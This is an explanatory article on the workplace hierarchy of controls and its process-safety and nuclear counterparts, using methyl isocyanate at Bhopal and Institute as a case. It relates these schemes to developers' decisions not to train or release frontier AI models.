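# The hierarchy of controls and decisions not to train or release frontier AI models

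## What the hierarchy of controls is

The hierarchy of controls ranks the measures that protect people from hazards at work. Its best-known version has five levels. From top to bottom, they are elimination (removing the hazard), substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls, and personal protective equipment such as gloves and respirators. Safety professionals use the ranking to choose between measures, and government safety bodies in the United States, Britain and Ireland recommend some form of it.

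Developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) also have to choose between measures against harm. They can decline to train a model, keep a trained model to themselves, offer it only to selected customers, or set terms on what users may do with it. Forgoing a training run might count as elimination, the strongest level of the hierarchy, while release restrictions and usage policies might count as administrative controls, near the bottom. Whether they do depends on what safety specialists mean by these terms and on when in a model's development each decision is made.

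### Hazard, exposure, risk and control

The Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from Ireland's workplace regulator, distinguishes "hazard" from "risk", which mean much the same thing in everyday speech, using the example of water on a floor. The water is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, because someone may slip on it. If the employer puts a physical barrier across the entrance, the hazard remains but the risk becomes very small. Mopping the floor would remove the hazard and therefore the risk.

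The barrier changes exposure, the contact between people and the hazard. A wet floor in an empty room is a hazard with no exposure. *Prevention Through Design* (Manuele, 2008), a guide for safety engineers, defines risk as the probability that harm occurs, combined with its severity. Severity can outweigh probability. The Health and Safety Authority always rates exposure to airborne asbestos as high risk because a single exposure may cause fatal lung disease, while it considers a short spell at a display screen very low risk.

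A control, in the broad sense, is any measure that removes a hazard or lowers the risk from it. Mopping a wet floor, putting a barrier around it and posting a warning sign are all controls. *What is a safety 'control'?*, a 2026 systematic review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, found no single agreed definition in the literature. The International Council on Mining and Metals, which the review discusses, uses a narrower definition that excludes management plans and behaviour-based safety tools and expects a control to have a direct, observable effect on an incident. Many written policies would fail that test and so would not count as controls at any level of the hierarchy.

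### The five levels, applied to one solvent

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, defines the five levels in its guide *Hierarchy of Controls*. To see how they differ, suppose a workshop cleans metal parts in benzene, a solvent whose vapour can cause cancer when inhaled.

Elimination removes the hazard at the source. NIOSH prefers it to every other control because no exposure can then occur, and gives the example of changing a work process to stop using a toxic chemical. A workshop that cleans parts with solvent might change its machining so that the parts come out clean. People easily forget to ask whether a hazardous task is needed at all. The Safety+Health magazine article *The Hierarchy of Controls* takes the case of a chemical splash during sampling and asks whether the worker needed to take the sample.

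Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with a safer alternative. Here the workshop still cleans its parts in solvent, but uses a less dangerous one. The Health and Safety Authority notes that laboratories now often use toluene instead of benzene because it dissolves similar things, is less toxic and, unlike benzene, is not classified as a carcinogen. Toluene can still cause severe neurological harm, though. Because a substitute can bring new risks, NIOSH tells employers to compare them with the original ones before switching.

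Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people by physical or technical means. The workshop still uses benzene but encloses or ventilates the bath. The Government of Ontario's *Workplace hazards* distinguishes local exhaust, which captures a contaminant at its source, from general dilution, which continually replaces the air in the whole workplace. According to NIOSH, the most effective engineering controls are part of the original equipment, block the hazard before it reaches the worker, need very little action from the user and prevent users from tampering with them.

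Administrative controls are work practices that reduce how long, how often or how intensely people are exposed to the hazard. NIOSH lists training, job rotation, rest breaks, adjustments to line speed, and limits on access to hazardous areas or machinery. The last of these matters a good deal for the second question above. In the workshop, the manager might admit only trained staff to the cleaning room and rotate them so that nobody spends a full shift there. The benzene is as toxic as before and its vapour is still in the air, so the staff's protection depends on their following the rules and on somebody enforcing them.

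Such rules can fail simply because they are inconvenient to follow. In a procedure called lockout, maintenance workers cut the power to a machine and lock the switch before they touch it. According to Manuele, investigators of electrocutions often find that the lockout station was in an inconvenient place, for instance 200 feet away on the floor above. Workers could be tempted to skip the step even if the installation met every relevant standard.

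Personal protective equipment, the last level, is a barrier the worker wears, such as gloves against skin contact or a respirator against vapour. It works only if people wear it correctly every time. The Health and Safety Authority says single-use dust masks cannot keep a reliable seal against the face and may give the wearer a false sense of security. NIOSH says employers should not rely on protective equipment alone when other effective options exist. They must provide it when other controls cannot reduce exposure to a safe level, or while those controls are still being developed.

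### How employers use the list

An employer starts at the top and moves down only when a level proves infeasible or leaves too much risk. Manuele says nobody should choose a lower level until they have exhausted the practical applications of the levels above it, because the upper levels depend least on how well staff perform and are harder for supervisors and workers to defeat.

He illustrates this with two plants of one company that run the same chemical-mixing process, with a lot of manual handling. After a reaction badly burns an employee, the first plant redesigns the process to run inside an enclosure, with automatic feeding and a control panel. The second plant follows the same hierarchy but can't afford a redesign. It has its supplier premix the chemicals, which is substitution, and installs some mechanical feeding equipment. These changes reduce the risk less than the redesign does,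 so the second plant also needs administrative controls.

Cost can therefore justify using a control below the top of the hierarchy, within limits. The Health and Safety Authority expects employers to reduce the remaining risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Manuele calls the risk that still remains "residual risk" and holds that it never reaches zero while an operation continues. Giving up the operation is a separate option, called risk avoidance.

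Employers usually combine levels of the hierarchy. *Hazard Prevention and Control*, guidance from the US regulator OSHA, recommends combining controls when no single method fully protects workers, and using interim controls until a permanent one is in place. A NIOSH training module, *Hierarchy of Controls*, gives the example of staff who prepare chemotherapy drugs under ventilated hoods while also wearing protective equipment. The hazard can hardly be eliminated, because the drug's toxicity is closely tied to how it treats the patient.

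A control can also create a new hazard. OSHA mentions ventilation that blows contaminated air into a room where other people work, and hearing protection that keeps a worker from hearing a reversing vehicle's alarm. It therefore asks employers to check that their controls still work at least once a year and whenever conditions change.

### Origins and variants

The idea of ranking protective measures developed over several decades of accident prevention. Britain's Factory and Workshop Act of 1878 required guards on machinery, and Raheemy and colleagues identify it as the earliest mention of a control in safety legislation. Industrial hygienists later preferred to control a hazard as close to its source as possible and to use protective equipment second. In 1955 the National Safety Council, an American non-profit body, printed one of the earliest formal rankings in the third edition of its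 *Accident Prevention Manual*. Its three steps were to eliminate the hazard; failing that, to guard or minimise it at its source; and failing that, to give the operator protective equipment.

In 1968 and 1973, the American physician William Haddon argued that injuries come from hazardous energy that escapes control and reaches a person, and he listed ten strategies for interrupting that process. In *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, Jensen compares Haddon's list with another early one by W. G. Johnson. Johnson's list begins with limiting the energy, while Haddon's begins a step earlier, with preventing the creation of the hazard. Jensen regards this as perhaps the most important difference. He says Haddon's first strategy is what people now call elimination, a term Jensen uses for both never creating a hazard and removing one that already exists.

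In 2007, NIOSH launched Prevention through Design, an initiative to bring safety decisions into every stage of the design process. NIOSH observes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest at the design or development stage. At that stage, nobody has yet bought the equipment or built a routine around the dangerous material. Manuele reports that many participants at a July 2007 workshop wanted the initiative to cover redesign as well.

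The hierarchy of controls has never had one official list of levels. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024), an article for the American Industrial Hygiene Association, describes the NIOSH pyramid as one version of a flexible concept. Some versions add a level for warnings, and others add one for isolation. These choices affect which level a limit on access belongs to.

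| Version | Levels, from the top | Where limits on access fall |
|---|---|---|
| National Safety Council, 1955, as Raheemy and colleagues report it | Eliminate; guard or minimise at source; protective equipment | No separate mention |
| NIOSH | Eliminate; substitute; engineering; administrative; protective equipment | Administrative, fourth of five |
| Manuele | Eliminate or reduce risk by design; substitute; safety devices; warnings; administrative; protective equipment | Devices that physically block access: third of six |
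| Health and Safety Authority | Eliminate; substitute; isolate; engineering; administrative; protective equipment | Isolation, third of six |
| Jensen | Eliminate; engineering; administrative, including protective equipment and recovery after an accident | Separation by distance, location or barrier: engineering, second of three |

Much of the disagreement can be resolved by recognising that the level of an access restriction depends on how it works. A locked store or a machine guard stops anyone who comes near, whatever they know or intend, while a rule about who may enter works only as long as people follow it. The Health and Safety Authority places locked storage under isolation but counts permit-to-work procedures, in which staff need formal authorisation for a dangerous job, as administrative.

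### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. The weights determine the model's output for any input, and they hold nearly everything the developer paid for. Because the weights are data, anyone with a copy and large enough computers can run the model without the developer's help.

The weights begin as random values, and training makes them useful. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous collection of text and computer code, often with images. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and shifts each weight slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months. The network learns grammar, facts and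 considerable skill at programming and science, because all of these help with prediction. Nobody chooses the skills one by one, so the developer does not know exactly what the model can do until it tests the model.

Next, the developer trains the model to be useful, partly on examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and receives a score from a person, another model or an automatic test. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to teach models to carry out long tasks with software tools and to refuse dangerous requests. "Training run" covers both pre-training and this later work, so a developer can face a decision about further training when it already has a capable model.

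Testing starts during training and continues afterwards. Staff and outside specialists measure what the model can do, including whether it can help with a cyberattack or with making a weapon, and they try to provoke harmful behaviour. Some tests give the model tools and let it act inside a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be closed off from outside systems. Meanwhile, the developer's own employees often start using the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. In workplace safety terms, exposure can begin at this stage, with the employees and any computer system the model can reach, well before a customer sees the product.

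Release is the last stage. Developers usually offer the model as a service, keeping the weights on computers they control while users send requests over the internet under a usage policy, which sets the rules for what they may do. The developer can then filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can also limit the service to a small group of customers, or keep the model in-house and release nothing. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. This is irreversible in practice because the developer cannot recall the copies, and people who have them can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

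## Process-safety counterparts and the evidence for the ranking

The five levels of the NIOSH hierarchy suit hazards that one worker meets during a shift, such as a bath of solvent. Process safety deals with chemical works, refineries and similar plants, where a single release can kill people well outside the site. Its engineers also prefer removing a hazard to containing it, but they reason from how much dangerous material a plant needs and how many things have to go right for as long as the material is there.

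### Kletz's argument and the four principles

In June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, England. A cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. Each pass through the reactors converted only a small part of the cyclohexane, so the plant kept a large quantity of hot, flammable liquid in circulation. In 1978, Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, published "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". It is his best-known article, and the disaster prompted it, according to the article *Trevor Kletz* in The Chemical Engineer.

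According to CEP (2012), a chemical engineers' magazine, Kletz suggested in a 1977 lecture that companies should concentrate on eliminating hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them.

Suppose a plant stores fifty tonnes of a toxic liquid. It needs strong tanks, alarms, shut-off valves, trained operators and an emergency plan, all ready for as long as the liquid is there. If the plant can run on a few kilograms instead, it could lose the whole stock without doing much harm, and it could do without most of these protections. Smaller vessels are also cheaper, and much of the progress in shrinking chemical stocks has come from companies trying to cut costs.

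This approach became known as inherently safer design. The word is "safer" because a design can only be safer with respect to some particular hazard, and may be worse with respect to another. In 1984 Kletz described four strategies, which he called intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* gives the plainer wording that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, adopted in 2007:

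- **Minimise:** keep less of the hazardous substance. At Flixborough, a reactor that converted more cyclohexane per pass would have needed a smaller stock.
- **Substitute:** replace a material with a less hazardous one, as in the second level of the five-level hierarchy.
- **Moderate:** use the material in a less hazardous form or under less hazardous conditions, or lay out the plant so that a release does less damage.
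- **Simplify:** remove unnecessary complexity, so that operators make fewer errors and the plant tolerates the errors they do make.

Moderation is perhaps the least obvious of these. *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), gives the example of ammonia. Pure ammonia escaping from a tank quickly vaporises into a toxic cloud. Ammonia diluted with water to 19% doesn't boil at ordinary temperatures, so a leak produces no large cloud. The diluted ammonia is still a serious danger to a worker who falls into the tank, but an accident that threatens the neighbours is much less likely. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) cites dynamite as an early case, in which Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it in an inert carrier.

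Minimising and moderating have no level of their own in the NIOSH pyramid. They make the hazard smaller or milder without removing it or putting a barrier between it and people. Manuele's version of the hierarchy covers them in its top level, which is for eliminating or reducing risk through design. A decision to train a smaller or less capable AI model would also have no level of its own in the NIOSH pyramid.

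### Inherent, passive, active and procedural safeguards

Process engineers commonly sort safeguards into four classes, which are, from most to least preferred, inherent, passive, active and procedural. This order appears in the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), which a committee of scientific advisers wrote for the US government after a fatal explosion at a pesticide plant. The committee notes that only the inherent class prompts engineers to eliminate or minimise the hazard; the other three control a hazard that remains.

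A tank of toxic liquid illustrates the classes. An inherent measure is to run the plant without the liquid, or with very little of it. A passive measure is a concrete wall around the tank, which holds any spill without moving parts, sensors or decisions. An active measure is a detector that closes a valve when it senses a leak, which requires the sensor, controller, power supply and valve all to work. A procedural measure is an instruction telling the operator to watch a gauge and close the valve by hand.

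The five-level hierarchy classes both the wall and the automatic valve as engineering controls. Process engineers separate them because they fail for different reasons. But even the wall may depend on people. It usually has a drain for rainwater, and if someone leaves the drain open, a spill runs straight out. The classes therefore describe how a safeguard mainly works, and an engineer still has to check whether a physical barrier depends on a rule or routine.

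### Product standards and nuclear plants

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish Guide 51 for committees that write safety standards for products. It sets out three steps for designers to take in order. They start with inherently safe design, which means changing the product or the way it operates to eliminate hazards or reduce risks. They then add guards and protective devices to address the remaining risks. Finally, they provide information for use, such as warnings and instructions. Users may then add their own measures, including training and protective equipment.

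Inherently safe design in Guide 51 is broader than elimination. A lawnmower with a slower blade would qualify, even though the blade can still cut. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, gives the popular short version, "design, guard, warn", and describes the safest approach as a redesign that removes the hazard.

The steps assume that somebody has looked for hazards before the product goes on sale. Laughery (2020), in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, warns that discovering a hazard only after a product is on the market can be expensive and dangerous, and that recalls and retrofits are a poor substitute for timely analysis. However, the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) treats it as inevitable that some hazards will emerge only while a system is operating, sometimes through an accident.

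A nuclear reactor needs radioactive fuel, so its designers can't eliminate the hazard entirely. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore asks for an inherently safe design "consistent with the operational purposes of the facility". ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which its inspectors use to judge operators' safety cases, explains that such a design avoids radiological hazards instead of controlling them. One way to do this is to keep only as much harmful material as the facility needs, much as Kletz proposed.

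For the hazards that remain, the principles list five kinds of safety measure, from most to least preferred:

1. passive measures, which need no control system or human action;
2. engineered measures that start automatically;
3. engineered measures that somebody has to start by hand;
4. administrative measures;
5. measures that mitigate the consequences, such as filtering a release.

An emergency pump therefore ranks one place lower if an operator has to press a button to start it. ONR accepts administrative measures where the demand is less severe or there is more time to act, but wants automatic engineered measures where protection has to be fast and reliable.

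ONR consulted on a new edition in 2026. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives the closing date as 18 September and the expected date of the final text as December. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the first four places in the same order and drops mitigation from the list. In it, ONR also asks operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" accidents that would lead to large or early releases. They can do this by showing that such an accident is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. This is a looser sense of elimination than NIOSH's, because an operator could practically eliminate an accident while leaving all the fuel that might cause it in the reactor.

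The schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Process-safety class | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | ONR, 2014 | Nearest of the five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Inherently safe design | Inherently safe design, a separate principle | Elimination and substitution |
| Passive | Guards | Passive measures | Engineering controls |
| Active | Protective devices | Engineered measures, automatic before manual | Engineering controls |
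| Procedural | Information for use | Administrative measures | Administrative controls and protective equipment |

### Methyl isocyanate at Bhopal and in West Virginia

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a liquid whose vapour is highly toxic when inhaled. Manufacturers made it from other chemicals as an intermediate, which they then reacted to produce pesticides. A plant that consumed MIC as fast as it made it would not have needed a large storage tank.

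In December 1984, water got into one of the large tanks at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a runaway reaction. The gas that escaped killed more than 3,000 people almost at once. The plant had several layers of protection, but the refrigeration unit for the tanks was shut down, the flare that could have burned off the gas was out of service, and the scrubber could not neutralise enough of it.

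From 1966, Union Carbide also made MIC at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, which Rhône-Poulenc and then Bayer CropScience later owned. In August 2008 a vessel exploded there and killed two employees. Debris hit the steel blast mat around a 6,700-gallon MIC tank, which the National Research Council places about 70 feet away, but the tank held. Federal investigators concluded that debris on a different path could have damaged a vent pipe and released MIC. Congress requested the study that the National Research Council published in 2012.

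The committee examined alternatives that the owners had considered over the decades. The table shows the main ones, matched to the four principles.

| Alternative | Principle | Effect on the hazard | Where the risk moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make carbaryl, one of the pesticides, without MIC | Substitute | No MIC for this product, though phosgene, another toxic gas, remains | A corrosive process with a lower yield and more polluting waste |
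| Make MIC as a gas and use it at once | Minimise | Little or no storage | Less pure MIC, and so more hazardous dust from the pesticide aldicarb |
| Make MIC from cyanate | Substitute | No phosgene, but some stored MIC | 1.5 kg of solid waste per kg of MIC, and many more reactors that could leak |
| Make MIC from diphenylcarbonate | Substitute, simplify | No chlorine or phosgene, and a less complex process | Phenol, a hazardous by-product |
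| Give each of four pesticide lines its own MIC unit | Minimise | A smaller stock on each line | Four times as many places for an accident |
| Cut the maximum stock from 200,000 to 40,000 pounds | Minimise | 80% less MIC to escape from storage | More frequent start-ups and shutdowns |
| Close the distant units and their aboveground tank | Minimise, simplify | No overnight pumping of MIC across the site | Outside suppliers of the pesticides that Institute no longer made |

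None of the options was best in every respect. The Institute plant, for example, made carbaryl without MIC until 1977. In 1978 it switched to a process that used MIC, partly because the yield rose from 86% to 92%, but mainly because of concern about pollution from the older process. The switch increased the MIC hazard, but the National Research Council considers that it might well have reduced the overall risk, depending on how much damage the pollution did and how likely a large MIC release was.

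Making MIC on demand came closest to Kletz's ideal. DuPont used to buy MIC from Institute, but when the authorities restricted its transport after Bhopal, DuPont began making its own in La Porte, Texas. It stored none and had only a few pounds in the process at any time. Institute could not easily copy this because its equipment used liquid MIC, whereas DuPont's process produced a gas, and because aldicarb needed very pure MIC to coat its granules properly. Purifying the gas would have meant storing some MIC again. The transport restrictions also led the chemical company FMC, which had relied on MIC shipments, to move production of its pesticide carbofuran to Institute.

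Reducing the stock was simpler. A smaller tank can release less, but it fills and empties more often, so operators have to stop and restart the processes more frequently. The potential for accidents is greatest during those periods, and the 2008 explosion happened during a start-up. The committee found no sign that Bayer had weighed one effect against the other when it chose 40,000 pounds rather than 30,000 or 60,000.

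Most of the owners' decisions added protection to the existing process and left its chemistry unchanged. When Bayer compared five ways of making MIC in 2010, the existing one was the only one that needed no new equipment, further research or fresh approval from the Environmental Protection Agency. NIOSH describes this difficulty with hazards in existing processes. Bayer's comparison also left out the quantity of MIC in storage and the risk of a release into the community, despite what had happened at Bhopal. A company's failure to choose an upper level of the hierarchy is therefore weak evidence about whether that level would have been safer.

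Bayer announced in March 2011 that it would not restart MIC production at Institute, after regulators cancelled the registration of aldicarb and local residents sued. The committee attributes the plant's decisions to business conditions and outside pressure, not to any systematic analysis of inherent safety.

### What failure probabilities show

Chemical companies often test their safeguards with layer-of-protection analysis. The engineer picks one accident scenario and estimates how often its initiating event, such as an overfilled tank, will occur. Each barrier then gets a probability of failing when the plant needs it. Multiplying the frequency by these probabilities gives the frequency of the accident:

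frequency of accident = frequency of initiating event × probability that barrier 1 fails × probability that barrier 2 fails, and so on.

Engineers commonly start from round figures like these and adjust them for the plant in question.

| Safeguard | Class | Typical chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Operator responds to an alarm, with enough time to act | Procedural | 1 in 10 |
| Automatic safety shutdown | Active | From 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, depending on the design |
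| Pressure relief valve | Active | 1 in 100 |
| Containment wall around a tank | Passive | 1 in 100 |
| Blast wall | Passive | 1 in 1,000 |

The figures broadly follow the ranking, but the classes overlap. For example, a well-designed automatic shutdown can be more reliable than a containment wall. Engineers also set the figures partly by convention, using the same beliefs about people and machines that produced the ranking, so the figures aren't fully independent evidence for it.

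If an initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year and each of two barriers independently fails one time in ten, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or once in a thousand years. A third such barrier would reduce it to once in ten thousand years, but adding more would never reduce it to zero. Removing the hazardous inventory from the plant eliminates this scenario, however unreliable the barriers are, because nothing is left to escape.

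The assumption that the barriers fail independently is often the weak point in this calculation. Suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut or a reduced maintenance budget. The chance that both fail is then 0.1 × 0.1 for the shared cause plus 0.09 × 0.09 for separate failures, or about 0.018. The accident now happens about 0.0018 times a year, nearly twice as often as before. If the barriers always fail together, the second adds no protection and the accident happens 0.01 times a year, or once a century.

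The error grows quickly when engineers claim that barriers are very reliable. The National Research Council gives the example of three layers that each fail once in 10,000 times. If the layers were independent, they would all fail together once in a trillion times. If just 1% of each layer's failures had a cause common to all three, the real figure would be about one in a million. The committee draws this lesson from Bhopal, where failures to manage risk were correlated across the layers of protection.

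ONR deals with the problem by limiting the reliability an operator may claim. Where a system relies on duplicate or diverse components, the operator should generally assume that a common cause will defeat it at least once in 100,000 demands. For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. ONR describes the figure as a judgement about what current data can support, and will consider a lower failure rate if the operator makes a strong case. An operator who needs greater reliability should provide at least two independent safety measures.

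Partial reductions of a hazard need a separate calculation, because they change the severity of an accident as well as its frequency. If a plant like Institute cut its stock from 200,000 to 40,000 pounds, and the extra start-ups doubled the frequency of a complete release from 0.001 to 0.002 a year, the expected release would fall from 200 pounds a year to 80. If the frequency rose more than fivefold, the expected release would increase. Harm need not be proportional to the quantity released, however, since a release too small to reach the nearest houses may kill nobody outside the plant.

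### Studies of the ranking, and its exceptions

Direct evidence is scarce for large accidents. The National Research Council contrasts them with air pollution, which millions of people are exposed to every year, so researchers can estimate its risk by counting deaths. Major chemical accidents are too rare for that, so estimates of their probability rely on engineering models of how well each layer of protection works, and carry the uncertainty of those models.

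Ordinary workplace injuries are common enough to study. In a 2022 systematic review of measures against accidents at work, Johnny Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that engineering controls are more effective than attempts to change individual behaviour, especially when workers do not have to decide whether to use them. This supports the middle of the ranking, where engineering controls stand above administrative ones. Raheemy and colleagues found that safety researchers have no agreed definition of a control, which is one reason such research is hard to pool.

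Visual Expert calls the safety hierarchy a useful and almost universally applied rule of thumb, but not a scientific principle. The criticism seems right for the lower levels. In practice, machines tend to be more reliable than people following instructions, but a badly maintained machine can easily be an exception. ONR's 2026 draft is cautious on this point, and generally "expects" measures with more passive features to be more reliable. The advantage of elimination over a barrier, however, is a matter of logic, because removing a hazard rules out the harm it could cause if a barrier failed. But this applies only to the hazard removed, not to whatever takes its place, as the change to the carbaryl process shows.

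Critics can also object that hazards in construction, mining and fishing change from day to day, so workers have to keep moving the guards, checking the substitutes and adjusting the ventilation. Every level except complete elimination then depends on what workers do. The division between engineering and administrative controls is therefore clearest in a fixed plant.

Defenders of the ranking can treat it as the order in which to consider options and compare total risk before deciding, without claiming that a higher measure is always better. ONR tells its inspectors to put an overall balance of safety ahead of rigid compliance with each principle. It also says that a measure near the top of its list does not rule out others lower down, which may still add to the defences. The National Research Council similarly says of inherent safety that an analysis that looks at one hazard too narrowly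 may overlook other outcomes or give them the wrong weight.

This defence is convincing, but it treats the ranking only as an order for considering options, so a high-ranked measure is not necessarily the safest choice. Somebody still has to assess what the measure does to the hazard and what it depends on.

### Two questions for classifying a control

The different schemes can be reduced to a pair of questions, which apply to a decision about an AI model as well as to a tank of chemicals:

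- What remains of the hazard once the control is in place?
- What must keep working, or who must keep complying, for the control to protect anyone?

The question about what remains separates inherent measures from the others, which the question about dependence then sorts into passive, active and procedural. Here are the answers for some measures against an MIC release.

| Control | What remains of the hazard | What must keep working, or who must keep complying |
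|---|---|---|
| Make the pesticide without MIC | No MIC, but the hazards of the other process | Nothing, as far as MIC is concerned |
| Use MIC as soon as it forms | A few pounds in the pipes | The process has to consume MIC as fast as it makes it |
| Put a blast mat around the tank | The full stock | The mat has to be intact and strong enough |
| Install a detector that closes a valve | The full stock | Sensor, controller, power supply and valve |
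| Tell operators to close the valve by hand | The full stock | Operators have to notice the leak, know the procedure and reach the valve in time |

Both questions matter because a measure can do well on one and badly on the other. A blast mat leaves the whole hazard in place but depends very little on what people do. A written limit on the stock may leave only a fifth of the hazard, but it works only while managers follow it. If the company replaces the tank with one that holds no more than 40,000 pounds, the same limit becomes part of the design, and exceeding it would require a construction project.

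The answers can also change with time. In February 2011, Bayer was close to restarting its MIC unit at Institute when a court ordered it to wait for a hearing. The company was making no MIC, so the hazard that worried the neighbours was almost gone. But the unit was almost ready, the court allowed preparations to continue, and the staff knew how to run it. For those weeks, a court order and the company's compliance with it kept MIC production from resuming.

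## Removing a hazard and giving up the activity that creates it

A pesticide maker can rid its plant of methyl isocyanate (MIC) by making the pesticide through a route that doesn't need it, as the Institute plant did with carbaryl until 1977, or by giving up production, as Bayer did with MIC in 2011. Only the first keeps the pesticide available to customers. Safety writers use "elimination" for both, which causes much of the disagreement about where a decision not to do something belongs in the hierarchy. It is clearer to use "elimination" for removing the hazard at its source and "risk avoidance" for deciding not to start or continue the activity.

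### One word for two decisions

NIOSH's definition of elimination leaves open whether the work continues afterwards. NT WorkSafe's *How to manage work health and safety risks* (2011), the Northern Territory's version of an Australian model code, is more explicit. Its preferred form of elimination is never to bring the hazard into the workplace, for instance by doing a job at ground level so that nobody can fall. It also covers removing a hazard that is already there, such as by clearing things people trip over or disposing of unwanted chemicals. But its examples of removal include not working in a remote area, which could mean moving the job or dropping it.

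Whether an employer has given up an activity depends on how one describes the activity. In the case from Safety+Health, a chemical splashed a worker who was taking a sample. If the plant decides it doesn't need the sample, it gives up sampling but still makes its product, so the change can be described as ending a task or as removing a hazard from the production process.

The simplest way to tell elimination from avoidance is to name the purpose of the work first. An employer who removes the hazard and still achieves that purpose has eliminated the hazard, while one who gives up the purpose too has avoided the risk.

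### The ISO list of risk treatments

The international standards body ISO separates the two decisions in its general vocabulary for risk management, which covers finance and projects as well as safety. Fraunhofer's *Risk Treatment* reproduces the definition from ISO Guide 73 (2009). Risk treatment is a process to modify risk, and it can involve:

- avoiding the risk, by not starting the activity behind it or by stopping it;
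- taking on risk, or more of it, for the sake of an opportunity;
- removing the source of the risk;
- making an event more or less likely;
- altering what follows if it happens;
- sharing the risk with others, for instance through a contract;
- knowingly keeping the risk.

ISO 31073 (2022), the current vocabulary, also separates removing a hazard from giving up the activity that creates it, according to the open textbook *Investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety*. So does ISO 31000, the main risk management standard, as summarised in Engineers Australia's *Risk treatment*. The 2007 wording of an older ISO guideline, quoted in BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, lists only avoiding, optimising, transferring and retaining risk, not removing its source.

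ISO's committees list avoidance and source removal as different options. The list is unranked, so it isn't evidence that either is better.

The textbook also points to a likely reason for the separation. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An organisation that removes a risk source can pursue the same objective with less uncertainty, but one that gives up the activity usually gives up the objective too. Wolters Kluwer (2021), a business publisher, gives the example of a chemical manufacturer that decides not to sell a product line in Japan because complying with local regulations would cost too much. The manufacturer avoids the regulatory risk but loses the Japanese sales.

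In practice, writers use these terms more loosely. According to a note in Guide 73, people sometimes call risk treatments "risk elimination", along with "mitigation", "prevention" and "reduction". The University of Aberdeen's staff guide, *Risk Treatment*, describes ending an activity as a way to remove the risk source, which merges the two options. Readers who see "elimination" in a policy therefore have to check what the writer proposes to do.

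### Risk avoidance in the American design standard

The American standard on prevention through design, ANSI/ASSP Z590.3, seems at first to rank giving up an activity above all other measures. The 2011 edition ranks risk avoidance first and elimination second. When the safety engineers' society approved the standard, ISHN's *ASSE oks standard for Prevention Through Design* (2011) also reported that it focused on the avoidance, elimination, reduction and control of occupational risks, in that order.

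However, the standard gives "avoidance" a narrower meaning than ISO does. Designers avoid a risk by choosing technology and work methods that keep a hazard out of the workplace, while employers eliminate a risk by removing a hazard already found there. An engineer who specifies a quiet machine for a new factory avoids a noise risk, and a manager who scraps a noisy machine in an old factory eliminates one, but both factories still make their goods.

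Z590.3 therefore ranks avoiding a hazard above eliminating it, but does not rank abandoning the activity above either. Its top level matches the Australian code's advice not to introduce the hazard and Haddon's first strategy, which is to prevent the hazard from being created. *Prevention through Design Process*, a page from CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, likewise treats the standard as a method for designing equipment, tools and operations, which assumes that some operation will go ahead.

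### "Avoiding risks" in European, British and Australian law

The European Union's framework directive on safety at work, Directive 89/391/EEC, sets out nine general principles of prevention. The first is "avoiding risks", the second is evaluating the risks that cannot be avoided, and the third is combating risks at source. The sixth is replacing the dangerous with something less dangerous. Britain copied the list into a schedule to the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999.

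In the directive, "avoiding risks" probably means finding a way to do the work that doesn't involve the risk, rather than closing the business. The second principle deals with risks that "cannot be avoided", and the work would create no such risks if employers were expected to avoid them by giving up the activity. The code of practice that once accompanied the British regulations took the same approach, and its example was doing the work in a different way.

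More specific British rules explicitly require employers to avoid a dangerous method where there is a reasonable alternative, but not to give up the purpose of the work. Under the Confined Spaces Regulations 1997, people may enter a confined space to carry out work only if it isn't reasonably practicable to achieve the purpose of the work without going in. The Work at Height Regulations 2005 forbid work at height where people could reasonably do the same work safely in some other way.

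Under the Australian code, eliminating a hazard may not be reasonably practicable if doing so would stop the business from making its product or delivering its service. The business must then minimise the risk using the lower levels of the hierarchy.

| Text | Where avoidance or elimination comes | What happens to the purpose of the work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO Guide 73, ISO 31073 | Two separate options, unranked | Avoidance usually gives it up |
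| ANSI/ASSP Z590.3 | Avoidance first, elimination second | It continues, by a safer design |
| Directive 89/391/EEC and the 1999 regulations | "Avoiding risks" first | It continues, with some risks left to evaluate |
| Confined Spaces Regulations 1997 | Staying out of the space first | It continues, if necessary by going in |
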